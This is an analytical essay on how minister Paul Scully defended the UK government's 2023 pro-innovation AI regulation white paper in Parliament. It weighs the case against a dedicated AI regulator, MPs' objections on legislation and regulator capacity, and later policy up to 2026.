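# Paul Scully's defence of the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation

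## The white paper and Scully's part in defending it

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) is a white paper, a statement of proposed policy that often comes before legislation. It set out how the UK government meant to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State who led the department, presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The government planned to rely on existing regulators, give them five common principles for AI, and pass no new law at first. It would not create a dedicated AI regulator covering all sectors.

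Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, defended this plan in the House of Commons until November 2023, in two debates and in written replies to MPs.

In the National AI Strategy of 2021, ministers committed to reviewing how the UK governed AI. A 2022 policy paper first outlined the framework, and more than 130 organisations and individuals responded. Many of them wanted stronger central coordination than the "small coordination layer" it proposed, and the government expanded that part in the 2023 white paper. The white paper was itself a consultation document. Responses were due by 21 June 2023, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *UK government adopts pro-innovation approach in new AI white paper*. The proposals were therefore formally open to change for most of the period in which Scully spoke about them.

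### What the government proposed

There is no generally agreed definition of AI, and the government chose not to write one into law. Officials instead described AI by two characteristics that they believed created a need for special treatment. Adaptivity means that a system learns from data. It finds patterns that people often cannot see and may come to make kinds of inference its programmers never planned, which makes its results hard to explain. Autonomy means that some systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for the outcome. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the example of a healthcare triage system that predicts a patient's condition from medical records and other data, then recommends treatment, in some cases directly to the patient. If the advice is wrong, it may be unclear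 who is liable, and the patient may have trouble getting redress.

The department preferred these characteristics to a strict definition because it expected a strict definition to go out of date. But each regulator may draw up its own working definition, so two regulators could disagree on whether a product is AI. The department promised to watch for such differences and help regulators align.

Ministers also wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. They reasoned that a chatbot that handles customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. They would not label whole sectors as high risk either, because an AI system that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger, even when the machinery belongs to critical infrastructure.

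Judging risk use by use takes knowledge of each sector. The government looked for that knowledge in existing regulators, the bodies already responsible for a sector or a field of law. They include the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection. A new cross-sector regulator, the department wrote, would bring confusion and probably conflict with their work. It asked the existing regulators to apply five principles, which build on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

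- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life cycle, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when, how and why an organisation uses AI, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
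- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The last principle is weaker than it may sound, because the government said its approach would create no new rights or new routes to redress "at this stage". Regulators would explain the existing routes and encourage firms to make them easy to use.

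The white paper uses a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, to show how the framework would work. The company uses AI to shortlist job applicants, which could disadvantage groups that employers have rarely chosen in the past. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the inspectorate for employment agencies would write joint guidance. It would cover what the company should tell people about its systems, how it should check its suppliers and detect bias, and how applicants could challenge a result. The company would follow the guidance with help from published technical standards. If it discriminated anyway, any legal penalty would have to come from equality or data protection law, because the framework's principles would not be legally binding.

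The government issued the principles without a basis in statute, so regulators would apply them at their own discretion, using the powers they already had. After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. Regulators would then need to show that they had taken the principles into account, though they could still decide that their sector required no action on one of them. The government also reserved the right to drop the planned duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. MPs would press ministers hard on both the delay and the possibility that the duty would never be introduced.

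The remaining element was a set of central functions, which is the name for the support that government would give to regulators from the centre. The department described seven:

- monitoring and evaluating how well the framework works;
- helping regulators to apply the principles coherently, including through central guidance;
- assessing risks across the whole economy and keeping a register of them;
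- supporting innovators, including through a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help firms to test new products or bring them to market;
- educating businesses and the public;
- horizon scanning, or looking ahead for new trends in AI;
- checking that the UK framework remains compatible with rules abroad.

The white paper relied heavily on these functions because each regulator oversees only its own field. The department accepted that some risks arise between fields, where no regulator has clear responsibility, and the central risk function was meant to address them. When a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, officials would identify a remedy, such as a change to one regulator's remit, but they would have no enforcement powers. Government would run the functions at first, and the department left open whether an independent body should take them over later.

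The department's plan did not cover access to data and computing power, the environmental sustainability of AI, or the balance between the rights of content producers and those of AI developers. The department also declined to change the law on who is liable when an AI system causes harm, because it considered the matter too complex and a decision premature. For foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses, it proposed close monitoring but no specific rules for the time being.

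### Scully's office

Scully had been the Conservative MP for Sutton and Cheam since 2015. According to the government's biography, *Paul Scully*, he became a junior minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on 27 October 2022. He moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 7 February 2023 and stayed until 13 November 2023. He was also Minister for London throughout. His rank, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, is the lowest of the main ministerial grades.

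Scully's connection with the white paper began before its publication. The earlier post included the Office for AI, as the government's page on it, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy*, records. That office was drafting the white paper in February 2023, as Scully told an MP in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). (Parallel Parliament is a website that republishes parliamentary debates and answers.)

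Scully had a wide brief at the new department. The official description, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*, has ten entries, including online safety, digital skills, semiconductors and digital identity. The ninth, on AI, is modestly worded and says the minister supports "the delivery of HMG's [His Majesty's Government's] AI programme in the House of Commons". It also mentions the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced only in late October 2023, so the description dates from the last weeks of Scully's term or later.

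Viscount Camrose, the Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, sat in the House of Lords. He was appointed in March 2023 to a role that CITMA's *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023) described as newly created, and he held it until 5 July 2024, according to his official biography, *Viscount Camrose*. IAPP's *The Viscount Camrose* states that he supported the AI programme in the Lords and handled all of the department's other business there. Because peers cannot speak in Commons debates, the department needed an MP to answer for its AI policy there, and Scully did so in both 2023 debates.

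Scully lost both ministerial jobs in Rishi Sunak's reshuffle of November 2023, and Saqib Bhatti took over the tech post. UKTN's *Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy Paul Scully sacked* (2023) listed the white paper, the Online Safety Bill and the semiconductor strategy among the projects from Scully's time at the department.

### The parliamentary record

Scully's speeches appear in Hansard, the official, lightly edited record of Parliament. On 22 May 2023 Scully replied to an adjournment debate, a short debate at the end of a sitting in which one MP raises a subject and a minister responds. Darren Jones, the Labour MP for Bristol North West, had secured the debate and told the House it was about the regulation of AI, though its formal title was broader. In the text in Parallel Parliament's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023), most of Scully's reply is about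 public investment and the UK's work in international bodies. The white paper takes up one paragraph in the middle and a few remarks near the end, where Scully responded to points Jones had made.

The general debate of 29 June 2023 is the richer source. Matt Warman, a Conservative backbencher, had secured it through the Backbench Business Committee, which allots Commons time to subjects that backbenchers propose. He opened by calling it extraordinary that the Commons had not held a general debate on AI before, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records. The motion was only that the House had "considered artificial intelligence", so it committed nobody to a policy. Scully closed the debate for the government, eight days after the consultation had ended, and had to respond to Conservative, Labour and Scottish National Party members who had just spoken. Ministers usually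 bring a draft from officials to such debates, but the passages in which Scully answered named MPs come closest to showing how he himself argued the case.

Scully's written answers need more caution, because they are good evidence of the government's line at a given date but poor evidence of what he personally believed. A written answer is a minister's published reply to an MP's written question. Officials help to draft it, and the department issues it in the minister's name. The questions Scully answered were addressed to the Secretary of State. Repeated wording also suggests shared drafting. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Scully's reply of 31 May began by describing the white paper's "proportionate, collaborative approach to AI regulation". He used the same opening sentence on 14 June to answer a question about the risks of emerging AI, and on 20 June to answer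 one about artificial consciousness. He also repeated a 31 May reply on responsible research almost word for word on 30 June.

Chloe Smith, rather than Scully, answered MPs' oral questions on AI regulation on 3 May, 14 June and 19 July. She stood in as Secretary of State until late July, after Donelan went on maternity leave in the spring. Scully spoke in the 3 May session, but about threats to public events, after an MP asked about the security of voting in the Eurovision Song Contest (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*). Some of the best-known phrases in the government's defence are therefore Smith's, including the distinction between "regulation and legislation", which she drew on 14 June (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023).

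The main occasions in 2023 ran as follows. The row for 29 March includes Donelan's statement (2023) to the Commons announcing the white paper.

| Date | Occasion and subject | Minister | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Written answer: safety of human-level machine learning | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 29 March | Statement announcing the white paper | Donelan | Donelan |
| 29 March | Written answer: adequacy of AI regulation | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
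| 17 April | Written answer: open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 3 May | Oral questions | Smith | Parallel Parliament |
| 22 May | Adjournment debate | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 31 May | Written answer: keeping pace with new AI | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 31 May | Written answer: responsible research | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
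| 31 May | Written answer: standards and guidelines | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 14 June | Oral questions | Smith | Parallel Parliament |
| 14 June | Written answer: risks of emerging AI | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 20 June | Written answer: artificial consciousness | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 26 June | Written answer: scrutiny of AI companies | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 29 June | General debate | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
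| 30 June | Written answer: regulating AI use and research | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 4 July | Written answer: policy on AI and machine learning | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 19 July | Oral questions | Smith | Parallel Parliament |
| 20 July | Written answer: reporting and licensing of large training runs | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
| 13 November | Written answer: date of the consultation response | Scully | Parallel Parliament |
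| 13 November | Written answer: AI in the public sector | Scully | Parallel Parliament |

The two November answers came out on the day Scully left office. In his answer on the consultation, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he reported that the department had set up the central risk function. He also promised the government's response "later this year", so that it could reflect the AI Safety Summit held earlier that month. The response appeared on 6 February 2024. Three weeks later Bhatti, by then the minister, discussed it with a group of MPs and peers. APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024) covers the meeting.

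## The case against a dedicated AI regulator

The government rejected a single AI regulator in one sentence of the white paper, at the end of a passage on regulating the uses of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that such a body "would introduce complexity and confusion, undermining and likely conflicting with the work" of existing regulators. The passage gives no example of a conflict and no estimate of its cost. The rest of the case is spread across the white paper, with a few additions from Scully.

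### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that AI's risks depend on where people use it. Donelan's foreword to the white paper compares using a chatbot to summarise a long article with using the same technology to give medical advice. A single rule for the technology would be too strict for the summary or too lax for the advice. The department added that not using AI can mean losing benefits, for instance in heavy industry or personal healthcare. Regulators had told officials that a risk assessment should count those lost benefits, and weighing them takes knowledge of the setting. Scully relied on this reasoning from the white paper when he closed the debate of 29 June 2023, but he did not argue for it.

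The department called existing regulators best placed to analyse risks in detail and enforce the rules. Scully told the Commons that the framework "draws on the expertise of regulators" and that the government would "work with and through regulators and others in the sector", according to the text on Parallel Parliament. Regulators can also use existing law. The Equality Act 2010 can apply when an AI system discriminates, data protection law requires firms to process personal data fairly, and product safety law covers many goods that contain AI.

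The claim that a new body would conflict with the existing ones appears only in the white paper, and the department did not explain how the conflict would arise. The strongest version of the argument would be roughly that AI is a component of ordinary products and services, so an AI regulator would share almost every case with an existing regulator. For example, a bank that used AI to decide on loans would answer to the Financial Conduct Authority for the lending and to the AI regulator for the model. If the two regulators disagreed, the bank might be unable to satisfy both. The new body would also need a legal definition of AI to set the limits of its remit, and the department had chosen not to write one.

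Ministers can also revise principles issued as policy without waiting for Parliament, and the department warned that rigid new legislation could slow its response to later advances. Scully argued this point harder than any other. Dawn Butler, the Labour MP for Brent Central, had complained that the government was letting the technology off the leash. Scully replied that flexibility kept the white paper up to date, and said its approach would help the government to manage "emerging and unforeseen risks". This is a good argument against detailed statute, but it counts only partly against a single regulator, which could also work from broad principles and rewrite its own guidance. The delay would come mainly at the start, because Parliament would have to pass an Act to give a new body enforcement powers.

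The last step in the argument is that lighter burdens help firms invest. Most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people, according to the department, and small firms often cannot afford both to comply with complex rules and to develop products. In a written answer of 29 March, available on Parallel Parliament, Scully promised to minimise "unnecessary compliance burdens on businesses". On 29 June he told MPs that industry supported the plans, citing the government's engagement with more than 130 organisations the year before, when developers, business users and funders had praised the approach's flexibility.

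That evidence is weaker than Scully made it sound. The organisations had responded to the 2022 outline, while the MPs were criticising the 2023 white paper. Scully also left out that many of the organisations had asked for stronger central coordination.

Scully's own part in the case is fairly narrow. He defended flexibility and working through existing regulators, but he did not argue at length against a single AI regulator in either of the 2023 debates.

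### The admission of 29 March and the proposed cure

The written answer of 29 March also contains an awkward admission. When an MP asked whether the government had assessed the adequacy of AI regulation, Scully replied that AI had so far been regulated indirectly, through overlapping frameworks such as data protection and competition law and through sector regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. "In some cases this led to confusion, gaps, and complexities", according to the answer on Parallel Parliament. This is best read as the department's admission rather than Scully's personal view. In the white paper, the department used nearly the same words on the same day to describe the harm a new regulator would do.

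The white paper illustrates the existing problem with a fictional insurer, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which wants to set premiums with an algorithm. The firm delays the product because it struggles to work out what data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law together require. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also feared that some regulators would stretch their remits to fill apparent gaps and make the incoherence worse. Overlap was thus already a problem, and a new regulator could add to it. The government had to show that it could reduce the existing overlap without risking more.

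The white paper proposed central functions to deal with confusion and gaps in regulation. To reduce confusion, officials would help regulators issue joint guidance to firms, look for conflicting interpretations of the five principles and work to resolve those that significantly harmed innovation. They would tolerate other differences, because the department expected and even wanted some variation between sectors. To address gaps, they would help settle which regulator was responsible for a new or disputed risk.

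None of this included a power to direct a regulator. The department promised to support regulators without undermining their independence. If two regulators gave firms contradictory advice, officials could bring them together, publish central guidance and report the problem to ministers, but could not order either to change its advice. Ministers could ask Parliament to alter a regulator's remit, but this would require the kind of legislation the government initially wanted to avoid.

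Coordination can still achieve a good deal when regulators are willing and the problem is mostly unclear guidance, but it cannot give them legal powers they lack. Self-driving vehicles are an example from the white paper. Britain's road safety rules rely on licensing human drivers, which does not work when software drives the car, and the department accepted that regulators alone could not resolve the uncertainty. It credited a specialist government unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, with helping to identify the gaps. The example supports having a central team to find such gaps, but it also shows that closing them takes further work.

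### A diagnostic tool and a hiring tool

The argument for existing regulators is much stronger for some uses of AI than for others. For example, an AI tool that helps doctors diagnose disease falls to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency if it counts as a medical device, and the agency had begun adapting its approach before the white paper appeared. In 2022 it published a roadmap on the requirements for AI and software in medical devices. It was also updating the rules for devices in general, and in Project Glass Box it examined how much people's ability to interpret an AI device affects the device's safety and effectiveness.

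The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected the agency to work with the Information Commissioner's Office and the National Data Guardian on protecting patients' data. But the tool's manufacturer still has an obvious lead regulator and product safety law to follow. A separate AI regulator would need its own medical expertise, or would have to defer to the agency that already had it. The government's objection to a new body is convincing in this case.

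An AI tool that shortlists job applicants has no comparable lead regulator. In the white paper's example of Good AI Recruitment Limited, the data protection regulator, the equality regulator and the employment agency inspectorate were to write guidance together, but the department put none of them in charge.

An employer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data, to find out whether a hiring tool unfairly rejects those from an ethnic minority. The department recognised that fairness can be hard to assess without such data and that two of its principles may therefore conflict. It left regulators to use their judgement. If the equality regulator urged employers to collect more data and the data protection regulator urged them to collect less, officials running the central functions could suggest a compromise but not impose one.

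A single AI regulator would solve only part of this problem. It could publish one code for hiring tools and give rejected applicants one place to complain, but the existing regulators would still enforce equality and data protection law unless Parliament moved that work to the new body. A more modest remedy would be to let the government's central functions name a lead regulator and set a deadline for joint guidance. This would keep the sector expertise that the government valued and give the central functions authority that the white paper did not give them.

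### Support for the approach and the case for one body

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, supported starting with sector regulators in the debate of 29 June. Scully praised Clark's advice to choose words carefully and keep cool heads about regulation, according to the text on Parallel Parliament. Starting with these regulators does not rule out adding another body later if they prove insufficient.

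One consultation question asked whether regulators were best placed to apply the principles and government best placed to provide oversight and run the central functions, but it did not offer a single regulator as an alternative. The department said it might later consider an independent body to take over the central functions. That body would have supported regulators rather than regulating firms itself.

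Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights has since made the fullest parliamentary case for a single body. It opened an inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. A different government had been in office for two years by then, so the finding is an imperfect test of the central functions set out in the 2023 white paper. But the complaint is very close to the one in Scully's written answer.

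The committee objects mainly to the first step of the government's argument, that regulation should follow use. Existing law applies mainly when an organisation deploys an AI system, and the committee argued that this lets large developers pass liability to customers who have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. An employer that buys a hiring tool may know little about how the developer trained it. Regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block a dangerous one, according to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026).

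The government anticipated part of this objection in 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that placing too much responsibility on the developers of foundation models would hamper innovation, because other firms could use the models in so many settings. That is a fair reason not to blame developers for every misuse, but a weaker one for exempting them from testing their models or telling customers about known faults, which they can do before they know every eventual use.

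The committee recommended an independent statutory regulator. It would monitor harms, act as a central contact for people with concerns, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* that it would also be able to take systems off the market. The committee wanted Parliament to legislate for broad principles and leave the detail to codes that a regulator could update more quickly. This would meet much of Scully's argument about flexibility, but the risk of conflict with existing regulators would remain. The committee also had no proven foreign model to copy. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose.

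### The position in 2025 and 2026

Labour ministers have kept the core of the 2023 argument. On 12 June 2025 Feryal Clark, a minister at the science department, was asked about the merits of an AI regulator. According to the text on Parallel Parliament, she replied that for most AI systems regulation should apply at the point of use, meaning where an organisation puts them to work, and that this was a job for the expert regulators. She added that the government was developing legislative proposals for the most advanced systems. Clark gave much the same answer on 1 September when asked again about an independent AI regulator, but Parallel Parliament's text of that answer does not mention legislation.

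Clark's successor on AI, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the point about existing regulators in November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, and defended regulation at the point of use again in February and May 2026. The government also continued to coordinate regulators by request. On 28 January 2026 the Secretary of State wrote to 19 regulators about enabling safe innovation with AI and asked them to publish plans, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament.

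Ministers became less definite in the autumn. Two days after the human rights committee reported, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson as saying that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. Narayan (2026) told a committee chair in a letter of 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created after earlier labour laws had achieved little for lack of enforcement.

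Narayan's modern example of expertise in government was the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, took a firmer line against new law, saying that Britain relied on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). He also said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models, which American companies build, if it passed its own law. This argument was not part of the 2023 case against a regulator. Constantin (2026), citing the Guardian, reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that officials feared the AI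 Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, countered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The department's argument in 2023 was about conflict between regulators at home. The new argument, that Britain has limited leverage over foreign developers, has some force for the most advanced models. It is a much weaker reason to leave hiring tools without a lead regulator, because employers using them in Britain are already subject to British law.

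## Objections over new law and regulators' resources, and Scully's replies

The MPs who criticised the white paper in 2023 complained that ministers were giving existing regulators neither new law nor enough staff to handle AI, and that the public would be exposed to the risk in the meantime. Few of these MPs objected to existing regulators handling AI.

### Jones's case for legislation

Darren Jones accepted much of the government's position in the debate of 22 May. He wanted Britain to stay attractive to technology firms, and he cited the Online Safety Bill to show how slowly Parliament makes law. But he disagreed with ministers' decision, as he understood it, to rely on guidance from regulators instead of new legislation on AI. Jones said that approach "feels incomplete to me", according to the transcript in Streetguide's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023), and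 added that most regulators lacked the capacity and expertise for it.

Jones contrasted the government's plan with the European Union's, which regulated AI according to risk. Britain had no plans for an AI law, and its data protection bill would loosen some of the privacy and consumer rules that already applied to AI. Jones wanted Parliament to find a faster way to legislate, with effective oversight and flexible enforcement. He also wanted safeguards in place before a tragedy or scandal occurred.

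Scully addressed this briefly near the end of his reply, urging Jones to "exercise caution" about saying that ministers saw no need for legislation. According to Parallel Parliament, he said, "At the moment, we are building on the layers of existing regulation", and added that the government would use regulatory sandboxes to work out solutions with scientists and firms. He did not respond on regulators' capacity, the European comparison or the data protection bill, nor did he answer Jones's question about what ministers would do about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) in election campaigns.

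Scully's correction was fair. The white paper anticipated a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to its five principles, so ministers had not ruled out legislation. Scully did not mention the duty in this debate or the one on 29 June, although it was his best evidence.

His answer left open when the government would legislate and what would persuade it to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had said it would drop the duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without one, but it had not yet decided how to measure that. It planned to publish its proposed measures, including any triggers for further intervention, six to twelve months after the white paper. The first monitoring report, which would consider the need for new law, would come at least a year after the white paper, in spring 2024 at the earliest. The Parliament would then have less than a year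 to run, so "at the moment" could easily mean until the next general election.

The delay mattered to some regulators, who had told the department that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles. Some respondents to the 2022 policy paper had also feared that principles without legal force would be unenforceable. A regulator has to put its statutory duties first, so a principle that rests only on a policy paper may have little influence when it conflicts with them.

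Even if the duty had been introduced promptly, it would have answered only part of Jones's objection, because it would have bound regulators, not companies, and given regulators no new powers to investigate or fine.

Dame Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of Ofcom, later made a better argument for waiting than Scully had. She told MPs on 25 October 2023 that she supported principles without statutory force (transcript in Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence*, 2023). She argued that writing the principles into law would not by itself let Ofcom act against deepfakes, because Parliament would still have to give Ofcom that specific responsibility.

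This is a good argument against a law that only restates the principles, but it strengthens the case for specific legislation. At the same session, the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher raised a fake audio clip of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, that had recently spread online. Jones had warned of this kind of fake five months earlier. Fletcher asked whether it was true that nobody in the country could order social media companies to take the clip down, and Dawes confirmed that it was. The Online Safety Bill, due to become law the next day, would let Ofcom hold the largest platforms to their own rules on disinformation, but Dawes did not expect those tools to be ready before the general election.

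### Regulators' staff and money

The department had itself found much the same as Jones about regulators' capacity. The white paper reported potential gaps "among many, but not all, regulators". Some lacked technical expertise in AI, or knowledge of how one use of AI can fall under several sets of rules. Others had trouble adapting to new uses or working with bodies outside their normal remit. The department still expected regulators to apply the principles with "the powers and resources available to them". It suggested a shared pool of experts as one remedy and asked respondents for their views.

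On 11 May an MP asked in a written question how much each regulator spent on regulating AI, what share of its budget that was, how many staff worked on AI wholly or partly, and whether the regulators planned to increase these resources. Scully's answer of 17 May, on Parallel Parliament, contains no figures. He said that identifying distinct "AI resource" was "not a straightforward exercise" and that officials were talking to regulators about their capabilities. He also said that the proposed central monitoring function would quickly reveal whether a lack of capability was holding the framework back, and that the government would give more detail in the autumn.

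An exact figure was hard to give because a regulator's data scientist may work on several subjects in a week, only some of which involve AI. But this does not explain why Scully offered no estimates or why he ignored the question about future plans. The department had already examined a small group of regulators whose work AI was likely to affect most. It had found that some were far advanced and others were asking for support, and Scully could have told the MP which regulators were in each group.

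Ofcom's evidence in October shows what a fuller answer might have included. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Dawes how many people Ofcom had working on AI. She said about 50 of its roughly 1,350 staff, just under 4 per cent, worked in data science and machine learning. The team had started with about 15 people some five years earlier. Dawes added that other staff worked on related technologies such as computer vision, so the total depended on which work counted as AI, much as the department had said. Even so, Clark could use the number to press her on whether the team was big enough.

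Dawes thought it was "enough for now" and said that Ofcom felt equipped to regulate AI within its existing remit. She also told the committee that the Treasury had held most of Ofcom's budget flat in cash terms for many years, and that Ofcom would need new money if the government asked it to do more on AI.

This helps Scully's case, but only for one regulator, Ofcom, which Clark observed was bigger than some government departments. Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority told the same session that his organisation was recruiting reasonably well but would need a tenfold budget increase to match technology companies' pay. Ofcom and the authority also shared work with the data protection and financial regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose central unit had about 18 people. The employment agency inspectorate, which the white paper expected to help write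 guidance on AI hiring tools, was not a member.

The promised detail came in February 2024, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its response to the white paper consultation. The response announced £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities, for research and practical tools. This was part of a package worth more than £100 million, of which £80 million went to nine new AI research hubs. Divided equally among the 19 regulators that the Secretary of State wrote to about AI in January 2026, for example, the £10 million would have come to about £526,000 each, only enough for a small team for a year or two. Still, by providing the money, the government accepted that regulators needed more than coordination, which Scully had not done in his answer.

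### Protection and pace

The debate of 29 June brought broader attacks on the white paper. Dawn Butler, a former computer programmer who sat on Clark's committee, told the Commons that she had at first thought it reasonable to extend existing legislation to AI, but the evidence the committee heard had changed her mind. Her examples included a passport application system that kept reporting that a person's eyes were closed when the person had a disability. Butler also said that people had no legal recourse if someone used AI to copy their voice. She said the government's approach to the technology was "to let it off the leash" instead of reining it in. She wanted binding rules, including a "digital Bill of Rights" that would outlaw the most dangerous uses.

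John Nicolson, the Scottish National Party's culture spokesperson, objected that the white paper let companies and public institutions try experimental AI on people and correct the flaws afterwards. He said it treated communities and industries "as guinea pigs", according to the transcript in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Alex Davies-Jones, closing for Labour, called the government's plan to test and learn "hurt first, fix later". She said the white paper was out of date only months after publication and complained that consultations and road maps would take up to two years.

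Scully also faced criticism from his own party. Jo Gideon, a Conservative, said that the white paper placed no new obligations on public bodies to be open about their use of AI, ensure that their tools were accurate and did not discriminate, or provide a way to challenge bad decisions. Davies-Jones made the same three points in such similar words that the two may have used the same briefing.

As an example of the danger, Gideon cited the Dutch tax authorities' use of an AI tool to detect childcare benefit fraud. The tool's mistakes had ruined innocent families financially and led the state to take thousands of children into custody. When families challenged the decisions, officials said it was not possible to access the algorithm's inputs, so nobody could tell how it had reached its results.

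Scully rejected Butler's description and again cited the white paper's flexibility. He dismissed Davies-Jones's speech as "word soup" and listed the government's investments in AI, according to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2023). Replying to Nicolson, he promised to balance innovation against protection in the creative industries, but he did not address the charge of experimenting on the public. He did not answer Gideon's point about public bodies.

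Scully had the stronger argument on whether the white paper was out of date. A principle such as fairness applies to next year's AI systems as well as to this year's, and Davies-Jones's main evidence was a line about the National Health Service in Donelan's foreword, which she found insufficiently forward-looking. Her complaint about pace was stronger. The department had promised to publish its consultation response within six months of the white paper, by the end of September 2023, but took more than ten months.

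Flexibility is a much weaker reply to the "hurt first, fix later" objection. It may help the government correct a mistake sooner, but only after someone has been harmed. The white paper created no new routes to redress, and the department asked in the consultation whether the existing ones were adequate.

Scully could have given a better reply, which Matt Warman had made when he opened the debate. Warman said that an employer who discriminates with the help of AI breaks the law just as one who does so without it, so Parliament should enforce existing law and look for loopholes. Public authorities also had equality duties that covered their use of AI. Nicolson's image of guinea pigs went too far, because existing law protected people against some of the harms he had in mind. But people are unlikely to challenge a decision if they don't know that AI played a part in it, and officials can't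 correct a decision they can't explain. Warman called transparency "absolutely essential", but Scully said nothing about requiring it of public bodies.

### What industry's support can show

Scully also replied that industry supported the plans, citing the more than 130 organisations that had commented on the 2022 policy paper. The government had gathered their comments in a ten-week call for views, and officials had met 39 of the interested parties.

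The respondents were more varied than Scully's summary implied, and included researchers, regulators, lawyers, trade bodies, unions and local government as well as start-ups and large technology companies. The department reported strong support for leaving regulation to existing regulators, which was fair evidence for that part of the plan. Firms are also well placed to judge whether the rules they have to follow are workable and what compliance will cost.

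Scully named developers, business users and funders, who can judge whether a flexible framework suits them but are less well placed to judge whether it protects other people. A developer's support for the framework doesn't show whether a rejected job applicant could find out why an AI tool had turned her down, and none of the groups he named is subject to such decisions. Some respondents wanted the framework to mention human rights explicitly. The department declined because it expected regulators to follow existing law anyway.

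Another problem is that the call for views closed on 26 September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisations that responded therefore could not say whether the government's plan had kept up with ChatGPT, which Davies-Jones had questioned. Scully had told Jones in May that people had first heard of ChatGPT only a few months earlier, and he gave this as a reason to work quickly.

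Companies continued to support the approach. In February 2024 the department named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the approach's supporters, along with academics and civil society. But the 2023 consultation also found strong support for giving the five principles a statutory footing, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*. Many respondents evidently saw legislation as a useful addition to the framework, much as Jones had.

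### The call for a bill and what followed

On 31 August 2023, two months after the June debate, Clark's committee also called for legislation. In its interim report, it recommended a "tightly-focused AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament, according to Inside Global Tech's *UK Parliament Publishes Interim Report on the UK's AI Governance Proposals* (2023). The committee warned that the UK could otherwise be "left behind" by laws made elsewhere, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation*.

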